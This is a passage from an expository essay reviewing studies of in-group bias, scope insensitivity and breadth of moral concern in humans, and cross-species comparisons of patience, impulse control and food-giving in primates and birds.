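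The players never learned who the others were, only which clan they came from. Before finding out what A had given, C had to decide how to respond to each of the 11 possible gifts, from 0 to 10 kina. The researchers could therefore see how C would react even to gifts that A rarely made. They ran the game with four combinations of clans:

| Players from the same clan | Punishment of A for a small gift |
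|---|---|
| A, B and C | Strong |
| B and C only | Strongest |
| A and B only | Weaker |
| A and C only | Weaker |

C was most willing to pay when the victim, B, came from C's own clan, whichever clan A belonged to. But C was somewhat more lenient towards an A from C's own clan. The A players expected this pattern, and gave less when they shared a clan with C.

They also gave more to members of their own clan, and fear of punishment wasn't the only reason. The researchers used the relationship between gifts and expected punishment to estimate what A would have given without any threat. The estimate was 57% of the average gift when B was from A's clan and 20% when B was from the other clan.

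The clans were not enemies, and the bias reduced people's concern for outsiders without removing it. There was some sharing and some punishment in all four combinations, and C spent more on punishment as A's gift got smaller.

It isn't clear how much of this bias depends on real ties. *Social Identity and Punishment* (Butler, Conzo and Leroch, 2014) describes an experiment by Lorenz Goette and colleagues in which the victim's group affected punishment in real social groups but not in groups the experimenters had just created. Butler's team, however, found an effect among 100 students in Rome whom they divided into groups at random. These students would pay more to punish an outsider who had cheated a member of their group than a fellow member who had done the same. Another 96 students played without groups, and they treated strangers much as the first students treated their own group. So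 people may treat everyone present as part of their group until someone divides them.

### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

Altruism towards a whole group is hard to explain by natural selection, since members who don't contribute still benefit. Hostility to outsiders also puts people at a disadvantage, because they lose chances to trade and risk dying in fights. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) argues that each trait could have spread because of the other.

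In their simulation, each person is either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant. Every generation goes through the following steps:

1. Each group of 26 adults meets another group. The meeting is peaceful only if both groups are tolerant enough. If a fraction T of one group and U of the other are tolerant, the probability of hostility is 1 − TU.
2. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026 in total. Parochial people gain nothing.
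3. A hostile meeting may lead to war. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant altruists have no quarrel and parochial people who aren't altruistic won't risk their lives for others. The probability of war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, since evenly matched groups avoid fighting.
4. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If one side wins, the losers also suffer a massacre, and the winners' children take the places of the dead.
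5. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share. The altruist gets back less than 0.001 of it.
6. People have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the new generation moves to other groups.

Suppose fighters make up 70% of one group and 50% of another, and everyone else is tolerant. The probability of hostility is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. The probability that hostility becomes war is 70% − 50%, or 20%, so war breaks out in 17% of such meetings. If the stronger group wins, the model sets the share of the losing group's survivors who die at 2.5 times the difference in fighters, or 50%.

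Within any group, tolerant people who contribute nothing do best, so both altruism and parochialism tend to die out. But groups with many fighters win wars and replace their rivals. The simulated population therefore spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruistic and about 15% were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85%, and two thirds of people were fighters. War then killed 3.6% of people per generation, less than a third of the rate estimated for early humans from archaeology and studies of small-scale societies.

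The simulation shows only that this could have happened. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence for the genes they imagine, and that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override human parochialism. But the simulated fighters do not foresee anything or solve any problems, so if Choi and Bowles are right, selection can widen concern from the family to the whole group without making anyone more intelligent.

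Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, doubt that competition between groups would have been enough to produce cooperation. In their simulations, groups quickly became alike, which left few differences for selection to act on. Competition alone produced cooperation only under a narrow set of conditions, including fairly low migration.

Repeated dealings between the same people did not produce lasting cooperation either. Generous reciprocators spread at first. Once everyone gives a lot, how a person would respond to a small gift hardly matters, so these responses change at random. People who give more than they receive from a stingy partner, but less than they receive from a generous one, can then spread. People who always give back less than they receive then replace them, and cooperation collapses.

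Cooperation within groups often survived when both mechanisms were present. The simulated people responded generously to generous gifts from their own group but gave outsiders less than they had received from them. Efferson's team found the same pattern in a new experiment in Papua New Guinea.

### Loyalty or expected returns?

Group bias is fairly small on average. In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of many experiments and found that people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group than with outsiders. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with a member of their own group would cooperate more than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time.

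People could favour their group because they care more about its members or because they expect more in return from them. The bias was 0.42 standard deviations when each person's payoff depended on what the other did, but only 0.19 when one person divided money and the other had no say. It was also larger when both people knew they belonged to the same group than when only one did. Both differences fit the idea that people expect fellow members to treat them well. But people still favoured their group when they had nothing to gain from the other person, so expected returns probably don't explain all of the bias.

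Dislike of outsiders seems to explain less of this bias, which Balliet's team found came from favouring the group rather than from wanting to harm others. Romano, Balliet and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017). They also found that people cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when their reputation was at stake.

Hostility does appear under some conditions. Butler and his co-authors describe an experiment by Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann in which members of two groups could pay to destroy the other group's money. They chose to do so 13% of the time, even though they gained nothing. A symbolic reward, too small to cover the cost, tripled that rate. Other experiments haven't found this pattern, and people who destroyed money may have been retaliating for earlier attacks.

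If people favor their own group mostly because they expect something in return, they are choosing partners more as vampire bats do, and group membership doesn't limit whom they are able to care about. The bias should shrink when they have reason to expect fair treatment from outsiders.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Scope insensitivity is valuing help for many about as much as help for a few. The best-known example comes from a survey that William Desvousges and his colleagues published in the early 1990s. Migrating birds were landing on ponds of waste oil and drowning. The researchers asked separate groups of people how much their household would pay for nets over the ponds, and gave each group a different figure for how many birds the nets would save.

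| Birds saved per year | Average payment | Implied value per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average payment by only 10%, so the implied value of each bird fell by a factor of about 91. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues later suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and name an amount based on how the picture makes them feel rather than on the number of birds.

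Limited budgets also help explain why the payments hardly rose, since a household that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds can't pay $8,000 for 200,000. The survey also described the numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cares about the survival of the species rather than about each bird could reasonably regard all three as small. The oil company Exxon paid for the research while it faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable.

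The economist Richard Carson replied in 1997 that good surveys do show sensitivity to scope. He listed more than thirty studies in which people offered more for a larger benefit, and only a few in which they did not. He blamed the failures on vague descriptions and on cheap methods such as stopping people in shopping malls, which is how Desvousges's team had found its respondents.

This answers the claim that people ignore numbers completely, but it doesn't show that people respond to numbers enough. A survey passes Carson's test if payments rise at all as the number rises, so in a large enough sample, $80 for 2,000 birds and $100 for 200,000 would pass. Economists can defend a less than proportional rise for many public goods, since a second park in the same town is worth less to residents than the first. That defence is weaker when each unit is an animal or a person that will otherwise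 die, because the last one saved has as much to lose as the first.

### One victim or many

Some psychologists have argued that larger numbers can even reduce compassion. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill in a questionnaire, then asked them for a donation. Those who read only about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave an average of $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) found that people offered more to save one named sick child than to save a group of eight.

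These findings have not held up well. Seth Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between having an identified victim and helping. Gilad Feldman and his colleagues have since repeated both experiments with much larger samples and found no clear sign of either effect.

The failed replications remove most of the evidence that people care *less* about many victims than about one. They do not show that people care in proportion to the number of victims, since someone who gives the same amount whether it helps one child or eight is still insensitive to the number.

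People can use numbers to decide whom to help when they can compare the options directly, even though their feelings don't reflect the numbers without that prompt. Kogut and Ritov found that the preference for one child reversed when people saw both appeals and had to choose between them. Each person in the bird survey saw only one number, so they had nothing to compare it with.

### Measures of breadth

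Psychologists have also tried to measure how wide people's concern is. The moral expansiveness scale, which Charlie Crimston and colleagues introduced in 2016, lists 30 entities, including family members, foreigners, murderers, chimpanzees, chickens, trees and coral reefs. People place each one in an inner circle of concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside (0), so totals range from 0 to 90. People with higher scores were more willing to make sacrifices for distant others, though most of the sacrifices were hypothetical.

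Adam Waytz and colleagues (2019) asked people to mark how far their concern extended on a map of 16 nested rings. The smallest ring contained a person's immediate family, and larger rings added everyone in their country, all people, all mammals and eventually everything in existence, including rocks. American liberals tended to mark a ring further out than conservatives did. Choosing an outer ring included all the rings inside it, so the maps don't show that liberals care more about rocks than about their families, as many readers thought. In a separate task, people divided 100 points among the rings, and liberals gave a larger share to non-humans than conservatives did.

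Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden (2025) measured universalism, the extent to which people treat strangers as generously as members of their own groups. They asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide hypothetical sums of money between a stranger and someone closer to them, such as a neighbour or a person of the same religion. Universalism varied a great deal both between and within countries, and people with more experience of democracy tended to be more universalist. An earlier US survey by Enke and colleagues found that people who were older, richer, rural, religious or male tended to be less universalist. It also found that universalists gave more money to global causes but less to local ones. Universalism is different from generosity, because a person who gives nothing to anyone also treats strangers and neighbours equally.

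A fourth measure allows a comparison with planning horizons. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin (2006) asked students to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, and then how much money they would give up so that the person at position N could have $75. The answers fitted

v = V / (1 + kN)

V is roughly what someone would give up for the closest person, and k is how steeply their generosity falls with social distance. If k is 0.05, they would give up half of V for the 20th-closest person and a sixth for the 100th. The formula is the same as the one for delay discounting, with social distance in place of time.

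However, the size of a reward affects the two kinds of discounting in opposite ways. Rachlin and Jones found in 2008 that people discount large delayed rewards less steeply than small ones, but that their generosity falls more steeply with social distance when the amount is large. If a single capacity determined how far concern extends in both time and social distance, a larger amount should have affected both in the same direction.

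### Does intelligence predict breadth?

Much of the evidence on how intelligence relates to group loyalty comes from studies of prejudice. Gordon Hodson and Michael Busseri (2012) found that among 15,874 British people, those with lower intelligence scores as children expressed more racist attitudes as adults. A review of many studies by Emma Onraet and colleagues (2015) put the average correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice at −0.19, a little weaker than the −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting. At that level, cognitive ability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in prejudice.

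Even this may reflect which outsiders people dislike more than how many. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) asked about a wider range of groups. Americans with lower scores on a cognitive test were more prejudiced against groups seen as liberal or unconventional, while those with higher scores were more prejudiced against conservative and conventional groups, such as Christian fundamentalists. Studies mainly about ethnic minorities and gay people would miss the second kind of prejudice. People who aren't prejudiced against a group also won't necessarily pay to help it.

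The global survey of patience by Armin Falk's team also measured altruism, and people who rated themselves better at maths were somewhat more altruistic. But self-ratings are a poor measure of intelligence, and a general willingness to give isn't the same as a willingness to give to distant people.

Children's choices are difficult to reconcile with the claim that concern broadens with intelligence. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked people whom they would save from sinking boats. Nearly all adults chose one human over 100 dogs, but children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as highly as a person's. Adults reason far better than six-year-olds, yet their concern is narrower in this respect. The children may not yet have learned what matters, as a defender of the claim could argue, but then broad concern would sometimes be a mistake,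 and its breadth would no longer be a measure of intelligence.

### Singer's argument and its rivals

The philosopher Peter Singer makes the best argument that reasoning should widen concern. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he accepts that altruism began with kin and small groups, as Hamilton's rule and reciprocity would suggest. But people who live together have to justify their actions to one another with reasons that others can accept. "Because it benefits me" is not such a reason, so they have to treat their own interests as no more important than anyone else's in the group. Someone who has accepted this can ask why it should apply only within the group, since from an impartial point of view, belonging to my tribe matters no more than being me. The same question then applies to nations and to species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because a person who steps on may end up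 somewhere they didn't intend to go.

There is some direct evidence that arguments can do this. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 American students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Meals containing meat then fell from 52% to 45% of campus purchases in the first group but stayed at 52% in the second. This change in behaviour was modest, but it followed a single class. Some students may have been responding to what their teachers seemed to want.

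Singer's argument shows where consistent reasoning might lead, but people don't have to follow it that far. They can believe that special duties to family or country are justified, and impartial reasons can support some of these duties, since children do better when particular adults look after them. Clever people can also use reasoning to justify caring only about the people they already care about, as educated defenders of slavery did at length.

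The rival view is that circles widen when people's interests, contacts and institutions change. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it (a correlation of about −0.21). Less prejudiced people may seek out more contact, so an experiment by Salma Mousa (2020) is more convincing. She assigned Iraqi Christians who had fled Islamic State to football teams that were either entirely Christian or included Muslims. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to train with Muslims six months later and to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. But they were not clearly more willing to eat at a restaurant in a mainly Muslim city. The albino rats that lived with one black-and-white rat seem to have generalised further, since they later helped black-and-white strangers.

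Trade may also widen concern. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran money games in 15 small-scale societies and found that people who bought more of their food in markets made fairer offers to anonymous partners. People who often deal with strangers have a practical reason to treat them fairly.

The two views can both be true, since someone who trades with foreigners may more easily accept an argument for treating them as equals. But they have different implications for Levin's claim. If concern widens mainly through reasoning, it should be broader in more intelligent people. If it widens mainly through contact and institutions, two equally intelligent people could differ greatly in whom they care about because one grew up in a port and the other in a country at war.

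### What people can care about

Group bias and the bird survey show whom people usually care about, whereas Levin's claim concerns the most they *can* care about.

What people say they care about is a weak test of their concern, since anyone can put coral reefs in the inner circle on a questionnaire or take the Bodhisattva vow. A stricter test is whether people change what they do when help fails to reach distant others.

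The campaign against smallpox passes this test. The World Health Organization first relied on mass vaccination. Where that failed to stop the disease, its teams searched for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and everyone born since then has benefited, whatever their nationality. Any remaining case could start the disease spreading again, so the number of victims was part of the campaign's goal. Scope insensitivity in individuals did not prevent this success, because the campaign tracked the number of cases and did not depend on its workers to feel how large it was.

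This is good evidence that humans can act for the welfare of the whole species, and no other animal has shown anything similar. But as with long plans, they did it through an organisation with records and a budget, and most of its workers needed only to care about doing their part well. So this is much weaker evidence that a person's concern widens as their intelligence increases.

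## Comparisons of many species at once

Comparing just two species, such as tamarins and marmosets, reveals little about why they differ. Researchers can test some explanations by giving many species the same task and checking which traits correlate with the results. No study seems to have measured planning horizon, scope of concern and intelligence together in many species. The closest studies compare impulse control, waiting and unprompted giving, mostly in primates, and use brain size as a proxy for intelligence.

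### Does general intelligence vary between species?

If intelligence increases with reach, species must differ in general ability and not only in particular skills. Primates seem to differ in this way. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) used an estimate of overall ability based on published experiments in which several kinds of primate had taken the same test. Some kinds, especially the great apes, tended to do well across tests. The estimate rose with absolute brain size but was only weakly related to brain size relative to the body.

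Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) looked at natural behaviour instead. They counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species, and adjusted for how much scientists had studied each one. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others. The combined score rose with brain volume and with performance in laboratory tests. High scores had evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

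These counts depend on what researchers chose to publish, and a primatologist may be quicker to write up a clever trick by an ape than the same trick by a lemur. Some of the categories also overlap. A chimpanzee that cracks nuts with a stone, for example, is both using a tool and getting at hidden food.

Within species, the evidence for g is weaker. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) gathered 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of cognitive tasks, which averaged 0.185. On average, an animal's score on one task explains about 3% of the variation in scores on another, though imprecise tests probably hide some of the link. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed the field and concluded that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still need to check that the shared factor is intelligence.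 Being calm and hungry, for example, might also help an animal do better on every test.

The biologist Anna Dornhaus is more sceptical, arguing in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* that one cognitive ability is a poor guide to others. A reed warbler can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own by very subtle differences, yet it will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own chicks. It seems reasonable to rank primates roughly by general intelligence, but much more speculative to put warblers or cuttlefish on the same scale.

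### Why related species are not independent evidence

Suppose four great apes have large brains and wait a long time for food, while four small monkeys have small brains and hardly wait. The apes may all have inherited both traits from one ancestor, and the monkeys from another. Brain size and patience might then have changed together only once, perhaps by coincidence, and the eight species would not be eight separate pieces of evidence for a link.

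Phylogenetic regression corrects for this by using the species' family tree. Ordinary regression finds the line that best fits the data and treats each species' distance from the line as independent of the others'. The phylogenetic version expects close relatives to miss the line in the same direction:

1. Researchers take a family tree that shows when each pair of species split.
2. They work out how much of its history each pair shares. If the tree begins 50 million years ago and two species split 10 million years ago, the two share 40 of the 50 million years, so the expected correlation between their departures from the line is 0.8.
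3. They fit the line in a way that discounts what relatives merely repeat. Four species that all correlate at 0.8 give about as much information about their average as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2, unrelated species.
4. They usually estimate from the data how strongly ancestry matters, as a number λ (lambda). If λ is 0, the method is the same as ordinary regression. If λ is 1, relatives resemble each other as much as their shared history predicts.

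The correction doesn't remove other confounds. If body size, lifespan and brain size rise together on every branch of the tree, researchers can't tell from the tree which of them matters.

### Impulse control in 36 species

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave 567 animals of 36 species two tasks. The cylinder task is the transparent-barrier test that Kabadayi also gave to corvids. The animal practises with an opaque tube, open at the ends, before the experimenter swaps in a transparent one. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another. It fails if it searches the old place.

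Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and brain size relative to the body did worse. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, but species that live in larger groups didn't.

The cylinder task fits the argument for Levin's claim rather well because, like Levin's dog at the fence, the animal has to move away from food it can see to get it. But it needs to look only a second or so ahead, and neither task offers a choice between a reward now and a better one later. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, praises the size of the comparison but denies that it reveals how self-control evolved. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, distinguish holding back a movement from giving up a small reward for a larger future one, and consider the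 second much more demanding. So MacLean's result links brain size to impulse control but provides little evidence about how far ahead animals plan.

The result also depends on which animals are compared, since corvids match great apes on the cylinder task despite their much smaller brains. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that larger-brained birds do better than smaller-brained ones, but that birds and primates don't fit on the same scale. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* shows that even a small songbird can do well. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which *relative* brain size was the better predictor of solving a problem. The same review calls the general link between brain size and cognitive ability highly controversial.

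A re-analysis of MacLean's data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reports that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the A-not-B task. The paper takes this as evidence that no other animals can inhibit a strong impulse. That conclusion is too strong, because only three of the data points came from birds, and ravens have since done very well on the cylinder task.

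### How long 13 primates will wait

Stevens (2014), in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, came closer to testing planning horizons. He compiled waiting times for 13 primate species, including the tamarins, marmosets, bonobos and chimpanzees from the earlier experiments. Waiting time was again the delay at the point of indifference, and the tamarins and chimpanzees were at the two extremes.

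Larger species waited longer. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.84 with brain volume, but also 0.89 with lifespan, 0.84 with home range (the area a group travels over) and 0.75 with body mass. With only 13 species, the differences between these figures mean very little, so the correlation with brain volume is not strong support for the claim.

The four traits are also almost impossible to separate. Their correlations with one another range from 0.91 to 0.98, because primates with large bodies also have large brains, live a long time and travel widely. Stevens therefore merged them into a single score, which accounted for 72% of the variation in waiting time. He acknowledges that this kept him from testing absolute brain size on its own.

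He could test relative brain size, and it had no relationship with waiting (a correlation of −0.06). Of the 13 species, tamarins have the largest brains for their body size but waited the least, while chimpanzees, whose brains are slightly smaller than their body size predicts, waited the longest. Deaner's results suggest that relative brain size is the worse proxy for intelligence among primates, so this is probably not a serious problem for the claim.

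Stevens prefers metabolism as the explanation. Small animals burn energy faster for their size, so they can't wait as long for food. He didn't have consistent metabolic data to test this. He doubts that lifespan is the direct cause, since living decades longer should make little difference to a choice about the next minute.

Home range is the closest measure in these data of how far animals' goals reach in space. Across the 13 species, those with larger home ranges tend to wait longer, although tamarins and marmosets show the reverse pattern. The general trend is consistent with a single scale of reach in time and space, but a large home range is not evidence that an animal has distant goals, and body size could explain both home range and waiting time.

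The phylogenetic regression led to the same conclusions as the simple correlations. Stevens estimated λ at 0.71 but couldn't distinguish it from 0 with so few species. A simpler way to see how much depends on ancestry is to compare only the closest relatives in the sample. Any difference within a pair arose after those two species split, so each pair is independent of the others. Stevens's figures include four such pairs:

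| Pair (larger brain first) | Brain volumes, cm³ | Waiting times, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin, common marmoset | 9.7 and 7.2 | 7.9 and 14.4 |
| Black-and-white ruffed lemur, red ruffed lemur | 32.1 and 31.1 | 17.9 and 16.6 |
| Rhesus macaque, long-tailed macaque | 88.3 and 64.4 | 19.3 and 26.4 |
| Chimpanzee, bonobo | 367.6 and 344.3 | 122.6 and 74.4 |

The species with the larger brain waited longer in two pairs and less time in the other two. This is a weak test, because the brains within each pair are similar in size and the rhesus macaques worked for water or juice while the others got solid food. But it suggests that the overall trend comes mainly from differences between large groups, such as apes and lemurs, and those differences may have evolved only a few times. Gorillas also don't fit the trend. Their brains are almost five times as large as a spider monkey's, but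 they waited 44 seconds, compared with 76 for the spider monkeys.

Testing more species helps, but has limits. In 2022 ManyPrimates, a project in which many zoos and laboratories follow the same procedure, published short-term memory results for 421 primates of 41 species. The animals had to remember where food was hidden for up to 30 seconds. Apes did best on average, and closely related species had similar scores. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of ancestry from those of ecology and social life, because related species tend to live in similar ways.

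### Patience and intelligence among chimpanzees

Comparing individuals of one species avoids most of these confounds, because chimpanzees differ much less from one another in body size and lifespan than they do from tamarins. Beran and William Hopkins (2018) gave 40 chimpanzees a choice between a small reward now and a larger one that arrived piece by piece. A chimpanzee that chose the larger reward could start eating at any time, but then no more food came. Chimpanzees that had higher general scores on a battery of tests about quantities, space, causes and communication tended to be better at waiting.

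This is some of the best evidence for Levin's claim in any non-human animal. The battery doesn't test patience, so the two scores have no built-in overlap, and 40 animals is a large sample for this kind of work. The smaller studies of cuttlefish and Eurasian jays also found that better learners or problem-solvers waited longer. In people, intelligence and patience are modestly related.

A chimpanzee that is calm around experimenters and pays attention might do well on both tests without looking any further ahead. Researchers also disagree about whether the battery measures one general ability. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) found no single general factor in the scores of about 100 chimpanzees on similar tasks.

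Even a real link among individuals of one species needn't hold between species. Individual chimpanzees might differ in patience because some concentrate better, while chimpanzees and tamarins might differ because tamarins have a much faster metabolism.

### Unprompted giving in 15 primates

The largest comparison of concern for others found no support for a link with brain size. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. They wanted to measure giving that nobody had asked for, which might explain why humans cooperate so much.

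Each group faced a sliding board outside its cage, with a handle at one end and food at the other. An animal could pull the board in and hold it there while the others ate, but it couldn't reach the food from the handle, and the board slid away if it let go. The animals first learned to pull the board when the food was close enough to take. Then they had five sessions of 70 trials with the food out of the puller's reach, and five control sessions in which those trials had no food. The researchers counted only the last two food sessions, by which time an animal had had many chances to learn that pulling got it no food.

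If the animals kept giving, the researchers blocked everyone's access to the food but left it in view. An animal that pulled because it liked seeing the food should have continued, while one that pulled to feed the others should have stopped. This is a good test of whether feeding others is a goal in Levin's sense. According to Burkart and colleagues, even small-brained monkeys can understand the task and pass its controls.

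Giving varied enormously between species. Lion tamarins, small South American monkeys, delivered food in 98.6% of trials in their last regular session, while ruffed lemurs delivered none in their last two. The best predictor by far was how much animals other than the mother help care for infants. Species with larger brains gave slightly less, at least when humans were excluded.

Burkart's team compared the explanations using AICc, a score based on how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Without the human data, the model based on brain size scored 19.9 points worse than the one based on infant care. By the usual conversion, e to the power of −19.9/2, it had about 1/21,000 as much support. The children's results fitted the trend for infant care well, but they can't do much to distinguish the two explanations, because humans have both large brains and shared care.

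The evidence for infant care is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Apart from humans, every cooperatively breeding species in the sample belongs to one family, the marmosets and tamarins, as *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out. Shared care and giving may therefore have arisen together only once among the monkeys. According to *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014*, the researchers also tested only one group for 11 of the 15 species, and a single group may not be typical of its species. Burkart (2015) found in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* that marmoset groups with more female helpers gave less.

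Birds provide some independent support. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* compared eight species of the crow family and found more giving in those that breed cooperatively. Males also gave more in species that nest in colonies. But it lists cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, both cooperative breeders, as having failed other tests of giving.

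The details of a test can greatly affect its result. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that captive bonobos didn't give food to others in either a choice task or Burkart's board task, although wild bonobos at Kokolopori share food even with members of another group.

Burkart's test also measures how readily an animal helps more than how widely its concern extends. Pulling takes little effort, and the recipients all belong to the puller's own group, which in marmosets and tamarins consists mostly of relatives. A tamarin that feeds its family in nearly every trial might do nothing for a stranger. Still, the results show that a primate can help others very readily without a large brain.

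### Do patient species give more?

If planning horizon and scope of concern were two aspects of one capacity, patient species should also be generous. Six species appear in both Stevens's and Burkart's comparisons:

| Species | Brain volume, cm³ | Waiting time, seconds | Giving in the board task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common marmoset | 7 | 14.4 | High |
| Cotton-top tamarin | 10 | 7.9 | High |
| Black-and-white ruffed lemur | 32 | 17.9 | None in the last two sessions |
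| Brown capuchin | 66 | 55.6 | Very low |
| Black-handed spider monkey | 107 | 76.0 | Very low |
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 122.6 | Low |

Of the species compared, marmosets and tamarins waited the least, gave the most and have the smallest brains. Because the two are close relatives, this is closer to one contrast than to six separate observations, and it can't establish that patience and generosity work against each other. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if a single capacity produced both.

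Parrots show the reverse pattern. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African greys did better than macaws at waiting for food, and in the earlier token experiment they also gave away far more rings than blue-headed macaws. Diet doesn't fully explain the difference in waiting, since African greys and blue-headed macaws both eat a wide range of foods. A few parrot species are no stronger evidence than a few primates, but opposite results in the two groups would make sense if patience and generosity evolve for separate reasons.
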